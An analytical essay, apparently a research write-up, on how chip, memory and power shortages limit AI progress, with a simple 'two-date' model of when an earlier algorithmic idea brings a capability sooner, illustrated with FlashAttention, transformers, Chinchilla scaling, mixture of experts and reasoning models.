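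Cheaper parts can also run short. Wei told investors in July that some products needed more testing and that testing machines were scarce. During the year, TSMC shifts money between fabs and packaging plants to buy tools for whichever step is holding up production. Wei also described a shortage of power management chips, which control the electricity going to other chips. TSMC makes them on decades-old processes, but most other chips made on those processes remain easy to get. An analyst on TSMC's October call described tight supplies of the lasers used in data center networks, according to 张.

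### Chips without power, and power without chips

Industry leaders have disagreed about whether chips or electricity holds back AI. In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei how many gigawatts of data centers TSMC's chips could fill. Wei replied that the bottleneck was still TSMC's wafers and that the United States had plenty of power. A few months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that Microsoft had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

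Both can be right, because chips and powered buildings don't always belong to the same company. The table gives an invented example.

| | Chips owned, by the power they need | Powered space | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Company B | 60 MW | 100 MW | 60 MW |
| Total | 160 MW | 170 MW | 130 MW |

The two companies together have more space than chips, but Company A still has 30 megawatts of chips in storage. A supplier looking only at the totals would conclude that chips are scarce. If Company A could rent Company B's empty space, all 160 megawatts of chips would run. In practice, renting solves only part of the problem, because the space may be in the wrong place, lack suitable cooling or already be reserved for chips that arrive next month.

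Short delays in opening data centers can also leave many chips idle, even while TSMC is unable to fill its orders. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that growth rate, the chips delivered in the latest three months make up about 24% of all the computing power delivered so far, and that share would sit idle if every data center opened three months after its chips arrived. Delays of two to four months have been common even at the best-funded sites, so a large number of unused chips at one company is to be expected.

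Finishing those buildings sooner would give AI companies a large one-time gain. Once the waiting chips were running, the number in use could grow only as fast as new chips arrived. In a lasting power shortage, by contrast, companies with nowhere to put chips would order fewer of them, and TSMC's order book would shrink.

TSMC has looked for signs of this. According to 张, the teams it sent to American data centers brought back good reports, and the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 adds that TSMC also considers its customers' finances and building plans, and that its estimate of demand still exceeds supply after these checks. But TSMC benefits from confidence in AI demand, and the large cloud companies it speaks to are the buyers most likely to have arranged power early. A smaller developer looking for its first large site would report more difficulty getting power.

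For the industry as a whole in 2026, the evidence favors Wei's view that chips were scarcer than power. Customers kept asking for more wafers than TSMC could make, and memory makers sold everything they produced. Power was the tighter limit for some companies and for anyone who wanted a large site in Northern Virginia or another crowded part of the grid.

### From 2027 to 2030

TSMC warned in October that its supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박. Yet it expects to open two 3-nanometer fabs in 2027 and to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity. A shortage can get worse even while supply grows very fast, if demand grows faster.

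TSMC may have raised its 2-nanometer plan in response to demand. At a spring event, it showed investors a chart with 2-nanometer capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When an analyst asked in July whether its capacity figures still held, Wei said they were now bigger. But more than doubling capacity in 2027 would not in itself exceed the spring plan, because growth of 70% a year multiplies capacity by 2.9 over two years. TSMC could reach the same total by doubling capacity in 2027 and adding 45% in 2028.

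The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that energy could slow AI before 2030, which is compatible with a shortage of chips in 2027. TSMC's 2026 spending should add wafers in 2028 and 2029. Analysts expected it to spend even more in 2027, about $75 billion on average, according to 张, and most of the resulting wafers would arrive around 2029 or 2030. A buyer who orders a large gas turbine in late 2026 gets it in 2031. If fabs expand on schedule and power plants don't, electricity could become the scarcest input toward the end of the decade. Smaller engines, fuel cells and interruptible grid connections make that less certain.

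The shortage could also end because buyers run out of money. 박 reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October call, as investors worried about interest rates and how AI companies would pay for their plans. Wei had said in July that demand would be strong until 2029 or 2030, but that he was not sure whether it would dip along the way. A dip would make chips and memory easier to get without any increase in supply, and would give suppliers another reason to be cautious about building.

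### What can change within four years

The table below lists what suppliers and buyers could add to their existing plans if demand for AI hardware rose unexpectedly in December 2026 and stayed high. The wafer entries assume that TSMC's fabs are still full.

| Within | Chips | Buildings and power | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost no extra new chips. Developers can rent chips from others, or move their own from serving users to research | Powered space that another company is willing to give up, and a few rented generators | Output of wafers, packages and memory |
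| 12 months | A few percent more wafers from existing fabs. Some wafers and memory taken from phones and PCs. New packaging lines in buildings that are already finished | Computers in a converted factory or warehouse, powered by fuel cells or used turbines | Leading-edge cleanroom space, and total memory output apart from small gains |
| 24 months | Wafers from unfinished fabs that TSMC reassigns to AI chips. Packages redesigned for another supplier, such as Intel. Some more memory from fabs that open in 2027 | The first buildings of a new site, powered by engines or small turbines, or by the grid where a substation has room | Output from fabs that nobody had begun to plan |
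| 48 months | Wafers from a fab planned after the surge, though perhaps not yet at full volume. Memory from newly planned fabs | A complete gigawatt-scale site, with new transformers and substations | Most new long-distance power lines, large turbines ordered after the surge, and new manufacturing processes |

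## When hardware caps the gain from an earlier algorithmic idea

If unexpected demand brings only a few percent more chips within a year, a developer with a new idea mostly has to run it on hardware it was going to have anyway, which is sometimes enough. A simple model shows when an idea that arrives six months early also brings a new capability six months early.

### The two-date rule

Suppose an AI developer wants to train a model with a new capability, such as writing a large program without help. Training takes three months and requires a certain amount of computing power, T. The developer has computing power C(t) in month t. An algorithmic idea multiplies what the hardware can do by m, giving the developer the equivalent of m × C(t).

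Researchers call this product effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build their forecasts on it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats a gain in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to more hardware.

The developer needs both the idea and the hardware, so the capability arrives at the later of two dates:

arrival = the later of (the month the idea exists, the month m × C(t) reaches T)

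The second of these is the hardware date. The three months of training come on top in every case, so the formulas leave them out. If the developer's computing power starts at C0 and doubles every 10 months, then:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(t ÷ 10)

Setting m × C(t) equal to T and solving for t gives:

hardware date = 10 × log₂(T ÷ (m × C0)) months

The logarithm is the number of times the hardware has to double, and each doubling takes 10 months.

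Now suppose researchers find the idea in month 12 instead of month 18. If the hardware date is before month 12, the developer is waiting only for the idea, so the capability arrives six months sooner. If the hardware date is after month 18, the developer has to wait for the hardware either way and gains nothing. If it falls between the two, the capability arrives on the hardware date instead of in month 18, so the gain is the number of months between them.

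### Three worked cases

The table applies the rule to an idea that triples what the hardware can do (m = 3).

| Computing power needed (T) | Hardware needed with the idea | Hardware date | Arrival if the idea comes in month 18 | Arrival if it comes in month 12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 C0 | 2 C0 | Month 10 | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| 9 C0 | 3 C0 | Month 15.8 | Month 18 | Month 15.8 | 2.2 months |
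| 12 C0 | 4 C0 | Month 20 | Month 20 | Month 20 | None |

The developer keeps the full six months if T is at most about 6.9 C0 and loses all of it if T is about 10.4 C0 or more, a threshold only 50% higher. Developers can rarely predict the computing power a new capability needs that precisely, so they often won't know beforehand whether a head start will help.

In the third case the idea is still very useful. Without it, the developer would need 12 C0 of hardware and would have to wait until month 36 instead of month 20. But having the idea in month 12 rather than month 18 doesn't shorten the wait any further.

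The two-date rule needs a correction for easier capabilities, which the developer could reach without the idea. If T is 3 C0, the planned hardware is enough without the idea by month 15.8. An idea found in month 12 therefore brings the capability forward by 3.8 months, and one found in month 18 has no effect. Finding the idea earlier helps only for the months when the hardware is enough with the idea but not without it.

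For a small idea, that period is short. If m is 1.2, ordinary hardware growth provides the same improvement in 2.6 months, so the idea can't bring any capability forward by more than that, however early it comes. An m of 3 is large for a single idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that all algorithmic improvements together raise efficiency two- to sixfold a year, so together they take 7 to 19 months to triple it.

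People who debate pauses in AI development face a similar question. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of a lab that temporarily stops running larger training runs. In one, the lab later catches up with an underlying curve of progress, while in the other it resumes at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie in between. If hardware sets the underlying curve, a lab makes up the time it lost in a pause, and for the same reason it doesn't keep the time it gained from an early idea.

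### How fast the developer's hardware grows

The results depend heavily on how quickly hardware was going to grow anyway. In the next table, m stays at 3 and only the doubling time changes.

| Doubling time | Gain if T = 6 C0 | Gain if T = 9 C0 | Gain if T = 12 C0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 months | 6 months | 2.2 months | None |
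| 15 months | 3 months | None | None |

Doubling every ten months is slow for a leading developer. OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year, which means it doubled every six months. Epoch AI finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Ten months fits better if a training run has to take place at one site, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled about that often.

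Growth in the installed stock of chips will probably slow. If chip sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Juniewicz and You (2026) measured, the stock's growth rate will fall toward 2.5-fold too, because a total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how long leading developers might keep expanding their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. If the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production allows. Whitfill and colleagues also project slower growth in OpenAI's computing power from about 2028, based on the company's own spending forecasts. An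 early idea that would have been worth six months in 2026 may therefore be worth much less by 2030.

C(t) also has to measure the kind of capacity the idea uses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If an idea needed four times today's capacity, the developer would have to wait about 11 months for it at the first rate and 17 months at the second. Having the idea in month 12 instead of month 18 would then gain the developer the full six months in the first case and less than one month in the second.

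### Ordering more hardware

The schedule so far assumes that the developer doesn't respond to the idea by buying extra hardware. Suppose that in the third case it orders more chips in month 12, as soon as it has the idea. With a lead time of nine months, they arrive in month 21, but the planned hardware is already sufficient in month 20.

An extra order helps in this case only if it arrives in less than eight months. Turning phone makers' wafer capacity into AI chips takes about six months, and an order with that lead time arrives in month 18. The developer then has 3.5 C0 of planned hardware and needs 4 C0, so the order has to add about 15%. The capability arrives in month 18 instead of month 20.

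Harder capabilities leave more time for extra chips to arrive before the planned hardware is sufficient. If T is 15 C0, that happens in month 23.2. Chips ordered in month 12 with a nine-month lead time arrive in month 21, when adding 17% to the planned hardware is enough. Chips ordered in month 18 arrive in month 27, too late to help. The wait is for hardware either way, but having the idea early saves 2.2 months because it lets the developer order sooner.

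One developer might find an extra 15% or 17%, but not if the idea is public and every other developer places the same order.

### Taking a larger share

Chips that already exist can reach a developer much sooner. If it increases its share by 25%, it has 1.25 × C(t) at every date, which moves the hardware date forward by:

10 × log₂(1.25) = 3.2 months

In the third case, the hardware date moves from month 20 to month 16.8, but only 1.2 of those 3.2 months come from having the idea early. The extra chips would have saved the other two months anyway, because if the idea had arrived in month 18, the developer could have acquired the same chips then and had the capability immediately.

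The extra share helps more in the second case, where it moves the hardware date to month 12.6 and the head start gains 5.4 months instead of 2.2.

If the extra chips all come from one rival of the same size, the rival keeps 75% of its hardware, and its hardware date comes 4.2 months later. This delay is longer than the time the first developer gains, because the same number of chips is a larger proportion of what the rival has left.

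Anthropic's deal to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center gives an idea of the size of such transfers. Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and estimates that Anthropic had at least roughly a million at the end of 2025, so the site would have increased Anthropic's computing power by up to 30%. A 30% increase equals 3.8 months of growth if computing power doubles every 10 months. If Anthropic's was quadrupling every year, the increase equals only 2.3 months, because Anthropic would have reached the same amount sooner without the deal.

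### Ideas that make existing chips more productive

A new capability may need a minimum amount of computing power, but an AI company can produce more of the answers it sells to customers with any amount of added hardware. If an idea halves the computing power needed for each answer, every chip already running can produce twice as many answers as soon as the developer installs the new software.

For a flow, the gain from a head start is the extra output in the months between the early date and the late one:

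extra output = (m − 1) × total of C(t) from month 12 to month 18

With hardware doubling every 10 months, C(t) adds up to 17.1 C0-months between months 12 and 18, where one C0-month is what the original hardware produces in a month. If m is 2, having the idea early adds another 17.1 C0-months of output, as much as the developer's month-12 hardware would produce in about seven and a half months without the idea. After month 18, monthly output is the same whether the idea came early or late.

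Fixed hardware limits the size of the gain from an earlier algorithmic idea but doesn't delay it. A developer with 20% fewer chips gets 20% less extra output from the idea, starting on the same day.

Speculative decoding is an existing example. A small model drafts several words ahead, and the large model checks them together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this raises the number of words a system can process by a factor of 1.6–2. If hardware doubles every 10 months, that gain equals 7–10 months of hardware growth. The method works only while the chips are waiting for data from memory. Once arithmetic is the limit, checking extra words takes extra time, so m depends on the hardware as well as the idea.

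An idea that reduces the computing power needed for training can affect both a flow and a threshold. In the third case, the developer can't train the new model before month 20. But from month 12 it can train models of the size it already makes with a third of the computing power, and use the rest for other work. Having the idea six months earlier is therefore still useful, even though it doesn't bring the new capability any closer.

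Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base the hardware estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory. If an algorithmic idea let each agent run on half as much hardware, the same shipments would support twice as many agents.

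### Why scarcity can raise an idea's value

When chips are easy to get, a developer can rent more of them to increase output, so an efficiency idea is worth at most the rent it saves. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that rent for $2,000 a month each, and an idea doubles their output. Renting another 100,000 chips would also double output, so the idea is worth at most $200 million a month.

If scarcity raises the rent by 30%, the idea is worth up to $260 million. If no more chips are available, it is worth whatever the developer can earn from the additional output. If enough customers are waiting to pay $3,500 a month for one chip's output, that comes to $350 million, before other costs of serving them. These figures are invented, but a 30% rise is realistic, since the hourly price of AI chips rose by about that much between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI.

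Developers need customers for the extra output. If every developer adopts the idea, the industry's output doubles, and prices may fall. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens (pieces of words), has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it at a fixed model size grows 3.4-fold. If supply and demand started out equal and those rates continued, demand would absorb a doubling of output in less than eight months. Epoch AI calls its measures of demand imperfect, and falling prices caused some of the growth, so absorbing the extra output could take longer.

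Scarcity has the opposite effect on an idea that needs more hardware than the developer has. Slower deliveries make the developer wait longer to use the idea, so more of the head start from finding it early is wasted. A developer short of chips therefore has good reason to put more of its researchers to work on efficiency.

### Capabilities that improve gradually

Many capabilities have no sharp threshold. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues tested how time horizon varies with training compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms were nearly the same within each family. Time horizon rose fairly smoothly as training compute grew about 10,000-fold, with some leveling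 off at the top. The evidence covers only these two families, and the researchers don't regard it as decisive.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in computing power needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of computing power. The first measure suits the threshold model. The second shows that better algorithms bring improvements even when hardware doesn't grow.

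A capability that improves gradually works like a long series of thresholds. In the worked example, an idea that arrives in month 12 immediately gives the developer every level of performance that needs up to 6.9 C0 of effective compute. Levels between 3.5 and 6.9 C0 arrive six months early, while those above 10.4 C0 arrive no sooner. An earlier idea is therefore less likely to bring no gain at all when improvement is gradual. But the gain is temporary, because from month 18 the developer has the same performance it would have had with the late idea.

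### Finding and testing ideas

The model treats the idea's date as independent of hardware, but researchers need computing power to find and test ideas, which reduces the gain in two ways. First, if a decisive experiment needs hardware that isn't available until month 15, the idea can't be ready in month 12. Second, testing takes chips away from training, and using 10% of them for tests delays the hardware date by a month and a half.

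Researchers disagree about how much limited computing power slows algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged past innovations and concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the pace of progress depends only on the computing power available for experiments, but they call this assumption contestable and chose it partly for its simplicity.

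The two views are easier to reconcile if each successful idea needs little hardware but a laboratory has to test many ideas that fail. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to neither final training runs nor serving users. Much of that computing power probably went to experiments.

Engineering work that needs few chips has the opposite effect, because it gives the planned hardware more time to arrive. Suppose a developer needs three months to turn the idea into reliable software before it can start training. The early idea is then ready in month 15 and the late one in month 21. The gain rises from 2.2 months to about 5 in the second case, and from nothing to one month in the third.

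### Ideas that lead to other ideas

An early idea may help researchers find the next one sooner, especially if it improves the AI models they use for research. The total gain could then exceed the original six months, and an idea that doesn't speed up progress at first could still do so later.

Two estimates of deliberate delays show that their effect depends heavily on whether research continues. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continued, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

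A wait that interferes with research has a much larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study a rule under which developers must wait 60 days before using each new AI model for research. The modeled delay to superintelligence was about four months, longer than 60 days because the wait applies to one AI model after another.

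These simulations model delays, so their results may not hold for ideas that arrive early. They do suggest that an early idea that improves a single training run may bring later capabilities forward very little, while one that speeds up all later research could bring them forward by more time than the idea itself was early.

Hardware can still slow this chain of ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this depends on whether better models can make up for a shortage of computing power. If researchers need more chips for every improvement, however capable their AI assistants become, slow hardware growth delays the later ideas too. A shortage of training data could also delay them, which would add a third date to the rule.

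### Unused chips and longer training runs

A developer may have chips that it isn't using yet. In a later estimate than its 15 million figure, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. It calculated that 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. Turning on all the waiting chips at once would have increased the working stock by 25–67%. For a developer with the same share of its chips waiting, that would make the hardware date three to seven months earlier.

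Most of those chips were probably waiting for installation, which companies can sometimes speed up. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to put delivered hardware into service in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

A developer can also start training before it has all the hardware and accept a longer run. In the third case, waiting for 4 C0 of hardware would mean starting a three-month run in month 20 and finishing in month 23. With the early idea, the developer could instead start in month 12 with 2.3 C0, and the same work would take 5.2 months and end in month 17.2. With the late idea, it could start in month 18 with 3.5 C0 and finish in month 21.4. The head start is worth 4.2 months here, compared with zero under the two-date rule.

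Longer training runs tie up chips that other projects need, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. Still, being able to run longer greatly weakens the rule for training. The rule holds best when a task needs all its hardware at the same time. For example, a service that has to answer a million people at once can't make up for missing chips by running longer.

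## Which algorithmic ideas have to wait for hardware

Algorithmic ideas differ in how much hardware they need before they help, and in which part of the hardware they use most. The two-date rule omits these differences by giving each idea a single multiplier, as if it helped equally on any amount of hardware.

| What the idea needs | Example | What a developer gets without extra hardware |
|---|---|---|
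| Only the chips already installed | FlashAttention | The full gain, once the software is ready |
| Large training runs to show most of its benefit | The transformer | A smaller gain |
| Large experiments to find or confirm it | The Chinchilla training rule | Perhaps nothing, because nobody knows the idea works |
| More memory | Mixture of experts | Cheaper arithmetic, but a model that takes up more space |
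| More chips for each user | Reasoning models | The new ability, for a limited number of requests |

Researchers measure how much an idea reduces the computing power needed for training by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the computing power the old method needs for a given result, divided by what the new method needs, so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function f(C) of the size of the training run, where the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) to match a run of size C with the old one. Large and small developers benefit in the same proportion if f is constant, but if f rises with C, the idea is worth more to a developer with more hardware.

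### Ideas that work on installed chips

Language models use a step called attention to compare each word in a text with the others. A modern chip does this arithmetic faster than its main memory can deliver the data, so the chip is idle much of the time. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, splits the work into chunks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. It runs two to four times as fast as the standard software did, without making the model less accurate.

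Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested FlashAttention and several other ideas on two small versions of the language model GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). FlashAttention cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger, making the whole run about 1.3 and 1.5 times as fast, respectively. If hardware doubles every 10 months, the larger speed-up equals about six months of hardware growth.

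They also tested rotary position embedding, a way of encoding word order, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. Their gains were about 1.9 and 1.8 in the smaller model, but only about 1.4 each in the larger one. Combined with FlashAttention, they gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. Sanderson and colleagues call such ideas compute-independent, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They stopped training long before the end of a full run, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit really shrinks as models grow.

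The tests by Gundlach and colleagues support the label better. They trained models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with and without four refinements that developers adopted after 2017, and found nearly the same advantage at every size. Most refinements gave less than a twofold gain on their own. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A developer that finds several such ideas early should therefore expect less from them together than their separate results suggest.

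Better training data may belong in the same group, since a cleaner dataset helps on existing chips as soon as it is ready. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Researchers have not settled whether better data helps more at larger scales.

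### Ideas whose benefit grows with scale

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words at once during training, so it can use many processors in parallel, although comparing every word with every other adds computation.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to predict text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of training in 2017 suggests it would need about 77 times less.

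Their projections also suggest how much such a gain depends on timing. Measured against an LSTM, the gain of a modern transformer grows by about 63% a year, while the computing power of notable training runs grows about 4.1-fold. The gain therefore rises roughly as:

gain ∝ C^0.35

Six months before the gain reached 77, developers would have had about half as much computing power, and the gain would have been about 60. For a developer with a hundredth as much, it would have been about 16. So a small laboratory would gain much less from the idea than a leading one, but a leading laboratory that got the idea six months early would gain only modestly less.

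The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than today's. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small errors in the measured trends would change the projections considerably. Engineers have also spent years learning to train transformers well, so an equally well-tuned LSTM might come closer to matching them. Several earlier studies found that changing a model's design hardly affected how its performance improved with scale.

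The difference matters to anyone applying industry-wide estimates to a small developer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That works out to a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain could have been only about 20-fold for very small training runs.

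Economic models represent this dependence on hardware in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. An idea that works equally well at every scale raises the whole line, while one that works better at large scale makes it steeper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which training compute sets a limit on capability, and better algorithms cannot raise capability past that limit until compute grows. The transformer was far from this extreme, because it already had a large advantage in small training runs.

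Some ideas have to wait for hardware because they make small models less efficient. Sparse attention saves work on long texts by comparing each word with only some of the others. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, it needed nearly twice as much computing power as ordinary attention in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52), but came close to breaking even in the larger one (a gain of 0.96). A developer without enough hardware to reach the break-even point gets no benefit from having such an idea early.

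The evidence for that pattern is thin, since it comes from two model sizes and the results for the larger one are inconsistent. The model with sparse attention reached a lower error than the standard model, which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's definition.

### Ideas that are expensive to test

If an idea looks useless in a small model, a laboratory may need a lot of hardware to discover that it works. The best-known case is how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any budget increase on a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling.

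Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the Chinchilla rule does better at larger sizes. At 2023 training budgets, it improves training efficiency by a factor of about 3.7, assuming developers had been following the Kaplan rule. Someone who guessed the better rule in 2020 would have had trouble showing its value with small models.

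Later researchers traced Kaplan's result partly to small models and partly to choices in the analysis, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. So more careful work on the same chips might have found at least some of the error sooner.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much computing it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Half could still have been developed if every project had been limited to eight H100 chips and the amount of computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, both far less than any serious AI company has.

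The hardware requirements of the more demanding innovations doubled every year. If a developer's hardware grows as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the share of it needed for such an innovation halves every year. But the catalog counts every innovation equally, however much it improved the model, and includes only ideas that worked.

### Ideas that need more memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all the experts. Sanderson and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters that performed about as well as an ordinary model with 7 billion and used only 40% as much computing power, but had 2.3 times as many parameters to store.

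If a developer made both models a hundred times larger and stored each parameter in two bytes, the ordinary model would take up 1,400 gigabytes and the mixture of experts 3,200. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so one copy of the ordinary model would need five chips and one of the mixture of experts 12.

How much this matters depends on the number of users. A developer with many users keeps every copy busy, so arithmetic largely determines how many chips it needs, and the idea still saves hardware. A developer with few users needs the 12 chips anyway and may end up worse off. The experts also sit on different chips that constantly exchange data, so the model needs fast network connections. When HBM is the scarcest part, as it may have been in 2025, an idea that uses more memory to save arithmetic is worth less than its compute-equivalent gain suggests.

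Researchers disagree about that gain too. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of 7 to 11 and expect most of the benefit in very large models, while Gundlach and colleagues use a constant 2. Neither team tested it directly. The figure of 11 comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model, which differed in many other ways.

### Ideas that need more chips for each user

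Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But each answer takes much more computation, so serving users requires more chips.

Suppose a conventional answer takes 500 tokens, a reasoning model needs 5,000, and the computation required grows in proportion. With the same chips, a developer can serve only a tenth as many answers using the reasoning model. If the developer's computing capacity doubles every 10 months, it would need about 33 months to offer reasoning to everyone without serving fewer requests.

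The developer can start sooner by using reasoning for only some requests. If it does so for 5% of them, the average answer takes 725 tokens, which requires 45% more chips, or a little over five months of hardware growth. A few customers with hard problems can use the new ability almost at once, while most users wait for more chips or for answers that need less computing.

Other ideas can shorten the wait for hardware. While a model writes, it stores data about every earlier word and rereads all of it for each new one, which takes memory and time. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2019, makes the parts of the attention step share most of this data instead of each keeping its own. Sanderson and colleagues report that in Shazeer's test it cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with almost no loss of translation quality. Training time hardly changed.

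Developers were slow to adopt it. Its advantage grows as models get larger and texts get longer, so in 2019 few developers had the problem it solved. The idea needed no new hardware, but it became fully valuable only when developers had large models to serve.

### Whether more research can replace missing chips

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, which could produce new ideas much faster than new chips arrive. Some researchers expect this to make little difference, because the extra ideas would all have to wait to be tested on the same hardware. Others expect researchers, human or AI, to find ways to get more out of each chip.

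Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio between two inputs, here research labor and computing power, when their relative price changes by 1%. A simple formula shows why it matters:

research output = (½ × L^r + ½ × K^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

L is research labor, K is computing power, and both start at 1. In the table, K stays at 1 and only L increases. The equal weights are invented.

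| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (limiting case) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips, is near zero, extra labor is useless without more chips. At 0.5, extra labor can at most double output. Above 1, enough labor can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

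*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, for leading AI developers and gets opposite results from two models. In the basic model, labor and computing power are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero. The second result makes sense if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest AI model, because a company whose experiments grow as fast as its hardware can't run more of them. Neither estimate is firm, because data on wages and research computing were scarce.

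Two other models can't show whether a shortage of chips holds research back, because each assumes an answer. Whitfill and colleagues tie algorithmic progress to computing power for experiments, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI time horizons in their model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

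A hypothetical lab shows how both sides could be partly right. It has enough chips to run ten large tests a month, and one idea in ten works, so it finds one good idea a month. If AI models propose ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the lab still finds only one, because it can't run more tests. But if the models also help it choose which ideas to test, so that two of the ten work, it finds two. Halving the compute each test needs would also give two, and doing both would give four a month on the same chips.

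The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste". In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automating coding helps less as experiments run short of computing power, while better taste can keep speeding up progress. The model leaves out the possibility that companies switch to research that needs fewer chips, which could remove the computing bottleneck. Partly for that reason, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, only slightly above the model's 26%.

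The most direct evidence is an estimate by METR, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold. If σ were close to zero, extra AI labor could not have done that without more computing power.

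However, Anthropic also had more computing power. It had more than doubled its spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026. So METR's estimate is evidence that AI labor adds something, but it doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

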